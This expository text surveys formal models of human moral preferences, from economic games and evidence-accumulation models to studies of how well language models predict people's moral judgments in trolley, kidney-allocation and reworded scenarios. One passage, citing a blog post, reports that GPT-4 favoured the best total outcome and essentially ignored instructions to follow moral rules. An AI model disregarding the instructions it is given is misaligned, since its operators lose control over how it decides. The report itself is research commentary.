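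Two more patterns emerged in the same way. Participants were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally without an adult than of those who did so with one. Courts draw a similar distinction, since a child may not understand that they are doing wrong. In other dilemmas there was no crossing signal, so participants couldn't tell whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but treated a man or a large person almost as an illegal one. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that this was motivated reasoning, with people giving the benefit of the doubt to those they already wanted to save.

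The same procedure found both the leniency towards children and the tendency to deny a large person the benefit of the doubt, and new experiments largely confirmed both. Accuracy gives us no reason to keep one and drop the other, even though many people would defend the first and few would defend the second. If we removed the term for criminals because we thought it a prejudice, the model would predict people's choices less well, and we would need a moral argument to justify the change. The advantage of the refined hybrid is that we can see the term, whereas a neural network can reproduce the same prejudice without anyone noticing.

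These models describe pooled answers, so they may not describe any individual. The John Templeton Foundation funds a project to build interpretable models of individuals from audio journals, questionnaires about values, and decisions in hundreds of dilemmas. It aims to predict a person's choices and show how the person reaches them.

### A preference for doing right

Economists usually study moral behaviour with real money, in games where doing right has a cost. Their first models of unselfish choices assumed that people care about how much money everyone ends up with. In some of these models people want others to do well, and in others they dislike inequality. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review the experiments that put such models in trouble. If only final amounts matter, people should choose the same way whenever the amounts are the same,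 but often they don't:

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People were more likely to accept 2 out of 10 when the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing than when it had been an equal split.
- In another game, one player can lie to the other, and in some versions the lie would benefit both of them equally. Every model based on amounts predicts that everyone will lie, yet a significant proportion told the truth.
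- In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give to a stranger. Some players who gave money would have preferred to avoid the game altogether. Others gave when their only choice was whether to give, but stopped giving when they could also take money from the stranger.

Capraro and Perc conclude that people have a preference for doing what they personally think is right, apart from the financial results. A simple formula for this idea is

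*U* = own payoff + μ × rightness,

where "rightness" measures how right the person thinks the action is in that situation and μ measures how much they care about acting rightly. Take the player with an offer of 2 out of 10. Accepting pays 2 and rejecting pays nothing. If the proposer could have offered an equal split, the player may think it right to reject, and that might be worth 3 to them, so they reject. If the only alternative was to offer nothing, the player may see nothing unfair in the offer. Rejecting it then has no moral value, and they accept.

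This formula could fit any behaviour if researchers were free to choose the "rightness" of every action, so it explains something only if they measure rightness separately. Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez did so in the ultimatum game. They found that which offers people considered fair depended on the proposer's alternatives, and that people tended to reject offers they considered unfair. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked participants to rate how socially appropriate each action was, and paid them if they gave the most common rating. Participants rated keeping all the money in the dictator game as far less appropriate than avoiding the game, which fits how people behave.

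Those ratings concern what other people approve of, which may differ from what a person thinks is right. Some evidence suggests that personal standards matter more when nobody is watching. In a study by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness, advice about what others considered appropriate made players more generous only if their choices would be public. Capraro and colleagues found that people gave more if they had first stated what they personally thought was right. That could also be because people don't like to contradict themselves.

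The rightness term is the part of the formula useful to a science of moral preferences. The parameter μ measures how much a person will sacrifice to act on their view, and a choice in a money game reflects both μ and the rightness term.

Even when people sacrifice money, it can be unclear which principle they are following. *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* describes a game that distinguishes between several possible principles. An investor hands over some tokens, believing they will be multiplied by four, but only the recipient knows the real multiplier, which can be two, four or six. For example, an investor might hand over all 5 of their tokens and expect 10 back, half of the supposed 20.

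| Recipient's principle | Returns if the multiplier is 2 (10 tokens) | Returns if the multiplier is 6 (30 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not disappoint the investor | 10 | 10 |
| Split equally | 5 | 15 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Moral opportunism" | 5 | 10 |

Moral opportunists always follow a respectable principle, but they pick whichever one requires less sacrifice. A model that assumed each person follows one fixed principle would describe them badly. It is also hard to say what their moral preference is, since each choice looks principled on its own.

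### What if everyone did the same?

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different moral term. They imagine a type of person, *homo moralis*, who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as they do. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* gives the formula as

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × *w*(*x*, *y*) + κ × *w*(*x*, *x*).

Here *w*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff to someone who does *x* when the other person does *y*, and *w*(*x*, *x*) is the payoff they would get if the other person did *x* too. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality. A person with κ = 0 cares only about their actual payoff, and one with κ = 1 cares only about the payoff they would get if both acted alike.

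In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Someone who expects the other player to cooperate compares

cooperate: (1 − κ) × 3 + κ × 3 = 3

defect: (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ,

and cooperates if κ is above 1/2. Someone who expects the other to defect gets 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and so cooperates if κ is above 1/3. This has an odd consequence for these payoffs. A person with a κ of 0.4 would cooperate with someone they expected to defect, and defect against someone they expected to cooperate.

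The formula doesn't include the other player's payoff, so *homo moralis* can look altruistic without caring how anyone else fares. It takes a careful experiment to tell the two apart, such as one where the players move one after the other and each person is asked what they would do in either position. Suppose people who would cooperate if they moved first are instead moving second, and the first player has defected. Altruists may still cooperate, because doing so raises the other player's payoff from 1 to 5 and lowers their own by 1. *Homo moralis* has no moral reason to cooperate, because if everyone acted as they do, the first player would have cooperated and the situation would never arise. Only the actual payoff then counts, so they defect.

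Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, list this game, the trust game and the ultimatum game as three that economists use to distinguish self-interest from social and moral motives. They also trained one copy of the language model GPT-4o on choices calculated for *homo moralis* and another on choices calculated for a purely self-interested player. Both copies endorsed self-driving cars that save the greater number, but only the self-interested copy became less willing to buy one if family members would be at risk. A formula about payoffs in simple games can evidently be extended to quite different cases, although the result depends on how the language model interprets those cases.

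*Evolutionarily stable preferences* reports that evolution favours *homo moralis* when people cannot observe each other's preferences and those with the same preferences may meet more often than by chance. This could help explain why people naturally ask "what if everyone did that?" It is not evidence that the answer is a good guide to what is right, since natural selection would favour the habit only for its effect on reproduction.

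### How a choice unfolds

The models described so far predict what people choose but not how they arrive at the choice. In evidence-accumulation models, a person gradually gathers noisy evidence for each option and decides when the balance reaches a threshold. Decisions become slower and less predictable as the evidence for the options becomes more evenly balanced.

Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, tested whether one such model could describe both moral and visual judgments. Fifty-three students in Zurich rated 73 pictures of social situations, such as robberies and sports matches, on how serious a moral violation each showed and how much of a frame it filled. Then, in a brain scanner, they made 320 choices between pairs of pictures. In some blocks they picked the more serious violation, and in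 others the picture that filled more of the frame.

In the best-fitting model, evidence builds up at an average rate of *k* × *E*. For moral choices, *E* is the difference between the student's own ratings of the two pictures, and *k* is how efficiently the student uses it. If *a* is the distance between the thresholds for the two options, and the noise has a standard size, the probability of choosing the higher-rated picture is

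P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × *k* × *E*)).

This is the choice formula from the kidney case, with *a* × *k* × *E* in place of the difference between the two values. When this product equals 0.7, the probability is again 0.67. If a student becomes more cautious and doubles *a*, the probability rises to 0.80, as it did when we doubled all the weights. Someone who chooses more consistently may therefore have stronger views or may take more care. We cannot tell which from choices alone, but response times can help, because caution also makes people slower.

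The same version of the model fitted best for both tasks. Students who used evidence quickly or chose cautiously in one task tended to do the same in the other. The brain scans differed more between the tasks. As moral choices became harder, activity increased in three regions, including the back of the right temporoparietal junction, an area that other studies link to thinking about people's minds. As visual choices became harder, activity changed in other regions, and no region responded significantly to both kinds of difficulty. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain has specialised machinery for moral decisions. But they compared moral choices only with judgments of a picture's size, so the same regions might respond to any difficult judgment about people.

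The two tasks differed in what counted as a "correct" answer. The correct picture in the visual task was the one that covered more of the frame, while in the moral task it was the one the student had earlier rated as worse. A student could therefore score 100% on the moral task by choosing consistently with their own earlier ratings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the similar decision process may be one reason moral judgments sometimes feel like perceptions of fact. That would explain the feeling, but it would not show that there are moral facts to perceive.

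### When a rule may be broken

The first hybrid gave each rule a fixed penalty, but people also make exceptions to rules, even in situations they have never met before. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) studied this with a rule nearly everyone knows, waiting your turn in a queue. The analysis covered 301 people recruited online. Each read about a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and said whether various people could go to the front. One had dropped a soup spoon and needed another, one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted to order a sandwich.

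The share of people who approved of jumping the queue varied gradually from case to case. If people had followed a strict rule against it, they would always have said no. A slightly better rule would allow it for anyone who does not want the main service, such as the customer who only needs a spoon, but that distinction could not explain the pattern either.

Participants also estimated how each case would affect the person jumping the queue and the people at its front, middle and end. They also estimated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. This is close to the estimate that *homo moralis* makes, except that it concerns everyone's welfare and not just one's own. Of all the estimates, it correlated most strongly with whether participants approved. The benefit to the person jumping the queue seemed to make no difference.

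The resulting model has three layers: the facts of the case, a person's estimates of the effects, and the verdict. Some facts affect the verdict only through the estimates, as when someone works out that jumping a queue to fetch a spoon would barely delay anyone. Others affect it directly, as when a person applies a rule without further thought. Unlike a list of exceptions, the model can give a verdict on any new reason for jumping a queue once someone has estimated the effects.

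These are correlations, and the causation could run in either direction. People who approve of jumping the queue may play down the harm to justify their verdict. Half the participants estimated the effects first and half gave their verdicts first, and the researchers found no effect of the order on the verdicts. This suggests that thinking about the effects did not change participants' minds, perhaps because they had already considered them. Verdicts about the airport differed from those about the deli and the bathroom, although the estimated effects on the queue as a whole were much the same. Participants may have been applying a separate rule for airports, or thinking of something that none of the questions covered, such as security.

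## How well language models predict moral judgments

The choice models described so far work only if someone lists the relevant features of each case in advance. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from descriptions in ordinary language, which is how people usually describe moral problems. They calculate how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and they learn to do this from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which contains moral judgments.

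### From a prompt to a prediction

To get a prediction, a researcher describes an act to the model and asks it to rate the act on a scale, for example from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The rating can vary between runs, so researchers often repeat the prompt several times and take the average. They do this for many acts, then compare the model's ratings with the average ratings from a group of people.

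The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a model's are −4, −3, 3 and 4. Both sets average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products of the paired ratings, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

*r* = (12 + 3 + 3 + 12) / √(20 × 50) = 30 / 31.6 ≈ 0.95.

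Despite the high correlation, the model's ratings are off by an average of 1.5 points, and it rates the two milder acts almost as extremely as the other two. A model whose ratings correlate highly with people's ranks acts much as people do, but it can still get the distances between them wrong, and those distances matter to anyone weighing one consideration against another.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on what researchers ask it. They can ask for its own verdict, the answer most people would give, or the answer one particular person would give. Many researchers ask for a verdict and treat it as a prediction of what people would say, although a model might do better if asked for the prediction directly.

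### Early tests

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples for testing whether language models could reproduce ordinary moral judgments. They excluded cases on which people disagree. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues first described Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments by Americans about everyday situations. Delphi could take account of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. People who checked its answers accepted more than 90% of them. In a 2025 paper, Delphi's developers acknowledged that it had limited awareness of other cultures and reproduced social biases.

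Models without special moral training soon predicted moral judgments well too. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. They also discussed whether language models could replace some human participants in research.

A later experiment led by Matthew Grizzard compared the ratings of GPT-4o and an older model, text-davinci-003, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlation was high, as in the example above, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

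### Centaur

One way to improve the predictions is to train a model on people's choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in words, including what every participant did at each step. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and took about five days on a single processor.

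The researchers held back 10% of the participants for testing. For every choice these people made, they noted the probability that Centaur had given to it and took the negative logarithm, so that lower scores are better. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. In terms of probability, these scores correspond to

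exp(−0.44) ≈ 0.64, exp(−0.58) ≈ 0.56 and exp(−0.56) ≈ 0.57.

Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what a person actually did. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment, and it did better than Llama on some kinds of experiment that were missing from its training. Binz and colleagues report that it also predicted behaviour well in an experiment on moral decisions.

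In the main test, however, Centaur received all of a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. This can make prediction easy, because someone who has pressed the left button ten times in a row will probably press it again. A harder test is to give the model only the instructions and have it complete the whole experiment, using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues did this for three experiments and found that Centaur's behaviour resembled people's, including the range of strategies that different people use. In 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues ran their own tests of this kind. They agreed that Centaur predicted people's choices well, but found that the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from that of people.

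The distinction matters because a definition of the good would have to cover cases nobody has considered yet, which have no earlier answers to continue from.

### Small changes in wording

A model's training data may include published moral scenarios and similar texts, so the model could match people's ratings by relying on familiar wording rather than on what the words mean together. Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this in 2025 by changing a few words in each of 30 scenarios to alter its meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rate both. The instructions warned both people and models that some of the acts would seem bizarre and that the odd words were not errors.

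One reworded scenario described someone closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People gave this an average of +1.22, while GPT-4o-mini gave it −3.28. The 2025 version of the paper contains many similar results:

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
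| Set traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Set traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Find an expensive briefcase and try to locate its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Find an expensive briefcase and try to locate its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. Rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama and only 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur's training on human choices seems to have made little difference, since its results were close to Llama's.

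Schröder and colleagues originally concluded that language models do not simulate human psychology. In October 2026 they retitled the paper and softened its claims, noting that the loss of agreement varies from model to model. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because thirty deliberately strange scenarios are a small sample and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025. More capable models may well agree with people more closely on such scenarios. Still, the experiment shows that a model's judgments can have a 0.99 correlation with people's on familiar cases and be far off on unfamiliar ones.

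Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" rather than "yes". A bias towards "no" favours leaving a lever alone if the prompt asks "Should she pull the lever?", but favours pulling it if the prompt asks "Should she leave the lever alone?"

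A model's inconsistency between runs gives some warning of such problems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on all three runs in 96.1% of scenarios, while a DeepSeek model did so in 86.6%. Changes to the text were more likely to reverse a model's verdicts in scenarios where those verdicts already varied between runs. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, which means that many verdicts that stay the same between runs will still be fragile.

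### Similar verdicts, different motives

A language model may reach the same moral verdict as a group of people but attribute different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b.

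The table shows how much the average rating rose or fell when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The figures for people come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
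| Was hostile or competitive | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the doctor favorably for reporting the fraud. But people saw a doctor who reported it as no more eager to help others than one who stayed silent, and as somewhat more hostile. The models rated the whistleblower as kinder than people did. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less closely linked to ratings of the doctor's character than in people.

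These differences could cause errors in other cases. If the doctor had reported the fraud to ruin a rival, people would probably think less of the doctor. A model that gives hostility almost no weight would miss that change, even though it had predicted the average verdict on the original story. Wu and Dreher's evidence for the weaker link is correlational, and many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make a link look weaker than it is. The difference in how people and models rated the whistleblower's wish to help is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all five models.

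### Kidneys and contested cases

The most relevant test for this project uses cases on which people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State put questions from earlier kidney experiments to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. The team began with 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. They put the full set of questions to each model 60 times and compared the answers with those of people who had seen the same pairs. They presented the results at a conference in June 2026.

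When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less reliably about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people chose those with more.

A second experiment showed how people and models rank these considerations. It used eight types of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models preferred the younger patient whatever the other differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the less frequent drinker. Moderate weights that trade one feature against another, like those in the choice models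 for kidney patients above, cannot represent such strict rules.

Dickerson and colleagues also used the cases from the experiment with patients A and B. The models agreed with people on the easy cases, where one patient was better in every respect. On the contested ones, most models often disagreed with the majority of people. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, while people gave more to time on the waiting list and to obesity. If people split 53 to 47 and a model sides with the 47 nearly every time, its error is making an almost even split look like a consensus. Siding with the minority is hardly a serious mistake when the split is that close.

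The models' answers were far more uniform than people's. Across the 14 original pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each listed model's answers. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly but the models rarely did. In an interview for *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility for the decision. If so, a model that never flips the coin misses part of people's moral views as well as their uncertainty.

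Comparing one model with a crowd is less fair than it looks, because one person asked the same question 60 times would probably repeat themselves too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model for many decisions, so the variety of its answers matters. That is a good reason to worry about a hospital using such a model, but a weaker objection to using one to predict people's choices, since a researcher could ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each patient.

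Newer models differ in their moral judgments. Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim compared several with people on trolley problems and similar dilemmas. According to their summary, reproduced in the economist Alvin Roth's blog post *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), GPT-4 favoured the best total outcome and essentially ignored instructions to follow moral rules instead. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a similar bias, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers came closest to people's. Because models differ in these ways and have improved quickly, it is unwise to treat any of these results as a limit on what language models can predict.

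### Predicting one person's answers

A model can predict a population's average judgment well without predicting any individual's judgment well. Suppose half of a population always gives a kidney to the patient with more dependants and the other half always gives it to the one who has waited longer. When the two criteria favour different patients, a model that predicts a 50–50 split is exactly right about the population, but its guess about any individual is no better than chance.

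A common way to predict an individual's answers is to describe the person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as they would. Wu and Dreher gave each simulated participant an age, a gender and student or non-student status. An age difference of almost 16 years changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. That may be partly because such facts reveal little about a person's moral views. Demographic characteristics were also of little help in predicting answers in the Moral Machine.

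Past answers are more informative. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each decided 40 kidney cases. They gave a language model 20 of each person's decisions as examples and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also fitted two simple models to the same 20 examples: a decision tree, which predicts a choice from the answers to a short series of questions about the patients, and a small neural network.

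| Method | Share of an individual's choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Eight language models, without examples | 54% to 64% |
| The same models, with 20 examples | 51% to 64% |
| Decision tree fitted to 20 examples | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to 20 examples | 82% |

The examples did not reliably help the language models, and some of the models became less accurate. The simple models' success shows that the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it, at least when it was given in a prompt.

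Further training worked better. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people and tested them on each person's other 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77%, about as good as a small neural network trained on the same pooled data. Neither model was given any information about whose decision it was predicting. The neural networks fitted to individuals, with only 20 examples each, reached 82%. The two tests did not use exactly the same decisions, but the comparison suggests that people differ enough that 20 of a person's own decisions are more useful for predicting their choices than nearly 4,000 decisions pooled from everyone.

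An accuracy of 82% has to be judged against how consistently people answer. They don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so even a perfect model of a person would make some mistakes. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues took this into account in a study of about 1,000 Americans. They interviewed each person for two hours, gave the transcript to a language model, and asked it to answer a large survey of social attitudes as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The model predicted their answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own. For example, if a person repeated 80% of their answers, a model that got 68% right would score 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

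This is a useful comparison, but people's consistency isn't quite the predictive ceiling. Suppose a question has two possible answers and someone gives their usual one 95% of the time, independently on each occasion. The two answers will match if both are usual or both are unusual, which has a probability of

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

A model that always predicted a person's usual answer would be right 95% of the time, more often than the person gives the same answer twice. So a model that only matches a person's consistency may still have room to improve. The survey also covered much more than ethics. A fair test of moral prediction would ask each person about the same contested cases more than once, as some of the kidney experiments have done.

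### Is prediction enough?

Most research on language models and ethics has concentrated on prediction. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models could match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. One can reasonably argue that a science of moral preferences needs only accurate predictions. Its first step is to find out what people would choose, and a sufficiently accurate model would show this even if nobody understood how it worked. People rely on many instruments they cannot explain. Insisting on a theory could even make the predictions worse, since simple theories leave out real patterns. Simple models of the Moral Machine data, for example, missed patterns that researchers later found with a neural network.

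Correcting people's mistakes takes more than predicting their choices. A model could predict every choice in the experiment with electric shocks without separating the participants who thought that company eases pain from those who refused to actively harm anyone. We could ask the model for reasons, but Wu and Dreher point out that the explanations a language model generates need not reflect what determined its answer.

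A model that accurately predicts people's moral judgments also reproduces their inconsistencies. People sometimes use statistics about a group to judge an individual and then condemn someone else for doing the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) found this pattern in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to a greater degree than in people. A model of human judgment should reproduce this double standard without exaggerating it, but a definition of the good would need some way to remove it.

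A defender of prediction could answer that these are just harder predictions. If a model could predict how each participant would choose after learning that company does not ease pain, we could separate the two groups without any theory of moral psychology. That seems right in principle, but ordinary data on people's choices cannot confirm that such predictions are accurate. Researchers would have to give people the new information and see who changed their mind, and they would have fewer opportunities to do this as the conditions became more unusual. An explanation of why people choose as they do would give some reason to trust the predictions that researchers could not check.

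There is also a mathematical argument against relying on observation alone. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues considered an idealised learner with access to unlimited examples of how people behave in different situations. The learner must produce a program of limited size that behaves as a human would more often than chance. They proved that no tractable procedure can do this for every possible pattern of behaviour, assuming that certain problems most computer scientists believe to be infeasible really are infeasible. A procedure is tractable if the time it needs does not grow unmanageably as the situations become more complex.

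The theorem concerns the worst case, and people's moral judgments may be much more regular. A small neural network predicted 82% of a person's kidney decisions from 20 examples, and children learn their community's moral rules without seeing every situation in which they apply. The theorem does not show that any particular model will fail, but it does mean that observing people's choices cannot by itself guarantee that a model will succeed in every case. Confidence in a model therefore has to come from tests or from some knowledge of how moral judgment is structured.

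How much a model's wrong predictions matter depends on how the definition of the good uses the model. If the good depends on what people would judge, the model only estimates it, and we can correct a bad estimate by asking people. If the good is whatever the model outputs, then closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito is very wrong because the model rates it that way, and people's disagreement could not be evidence of an error.

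## Inconsistent and unstable moral preferences

Asking people can correct a model's mistake only if they would give the same answer when asked again. In contested cases, their answers often change from one day to the next or with the wording of the question. Some people's answers fit no ranking of the options, even when they answer each question the same way every time.

### Asking about the same patients again

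Boerstler and colleagues designed their kidney experiment to measure how often people change their answers. They ran two studies, the first with 30 recruits and the second with 82, and asked each person to decide 60 cases in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared once in every session of the first study and twice in every session of the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated cases. Many people dropped out, so the analysis covers only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

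A person's stability in a case is the share of their answers that match the choice they made more often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% in the three easy cases but only 85.8% to 87.9% in the three contested ones. It was 86.4% for patients A and B, who divided participants almost evenly. In the first study, only one case divided people enough to count as contested, and stability there was 89.7%. On these figures, people departed from their usual choice in 10% to 14% of their answers to contested cases, although the paper's summary gives 10% to 18%.

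Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. When choosing between patients A and B, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their other answers). People were less stable when the two patients were nearly level according to the weights the researchers had estimated for that person, as the choice models described earlier predict. The correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43, but part of it comes from the estimation method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated cases.

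Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. More than half of the apparent inconsistency within a person comes from the small samples, since each session supplied only about 60 answers. When the researchers trained the session models on the answers of an imaginary participant who always followed fixed rules, the models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

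### A ceiling on prediction

A model that always predicted each participant's usual choice between patients A and B would be right 86.4% of the time. If participants' departures from their usual choices are unpredictable, no model could do better on this case. A model that predicted A for everyone would be right 52.9% of the time.

The figure is slightly too high because it treats whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin on each of 20 occasions would average about 59% stability, not 50%. The ceiling also depends on the mix of cases. Average stability across all six repeated cases in the second study was 93.1%, so a researcher can raise a model's accuracy by including more easy cases.

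Someone with a stability of 86.4% would give different answers on two occasions nearly a quarter of the time. Most surveys include each question only once, so this person's recorded answer would match their usual choice only 86.4% of the time. If the researcher asked five times and took the majority answer, it would match about 98% of the time, assuming the answers were independent. Repeating the question is especially useful for contested cases, since they show most clearly where a person's preference switches from one patient to another.

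### Order and wording

Repetition averages out random variation, but not an influence that pushes most people the same way. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One had a guaranteed result, and the other had a one-third chance that everyone would live and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die. In one group, the guaranteed result was described as "200 people will be saved", and 72% chose it. In another group, the same result was described as "400 people will die", and 22% chose it.

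This example is unusually dramatic. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In the experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that a random person who read the favourable wording would give a higher rating than a random person who read the unfavourable one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

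When each group sees only one version, we can't tell exactly how many people the wording would sway. In the disease problem, the difference between 72% and 22% means that at least 50% of people would choose differently in the two versions, but the figure could be as high as 94% if some switched in the opposite direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave both versions to the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, which tested four types of framing effect.

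Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though philosophers compare similar cases for a living. Their larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Participants rated how bad it would be to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it towards one person, and by pushing someone into its path or dropping them through a trapdoor.

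On average, participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 out of 7 for badness when it came first, and 4.2 when it came after the other dilemma. The order also affected whether they rated the two acts equally bad. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% did so when diverting came first and 56% when it came second. The philosophers did no better than other academics on a version of the disease problem. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce either effect.

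One result from 2012 did not replicate in the larger test. Philosophers in the 2012 study were more likely to accept the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing as a means to an end as worse than killing as a side effect, if they rated diverting before pushing (62%, compared with 46% for the reverse order). In the larger test, the figures were 59% and 62%. The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

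Philosophers may still do better in some cases. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and other people. Wording influenced both groups overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman, describing the result as saving the five or killing the one had a clear effect only on the non-philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody could have predicted which cases philosophers would handle better.

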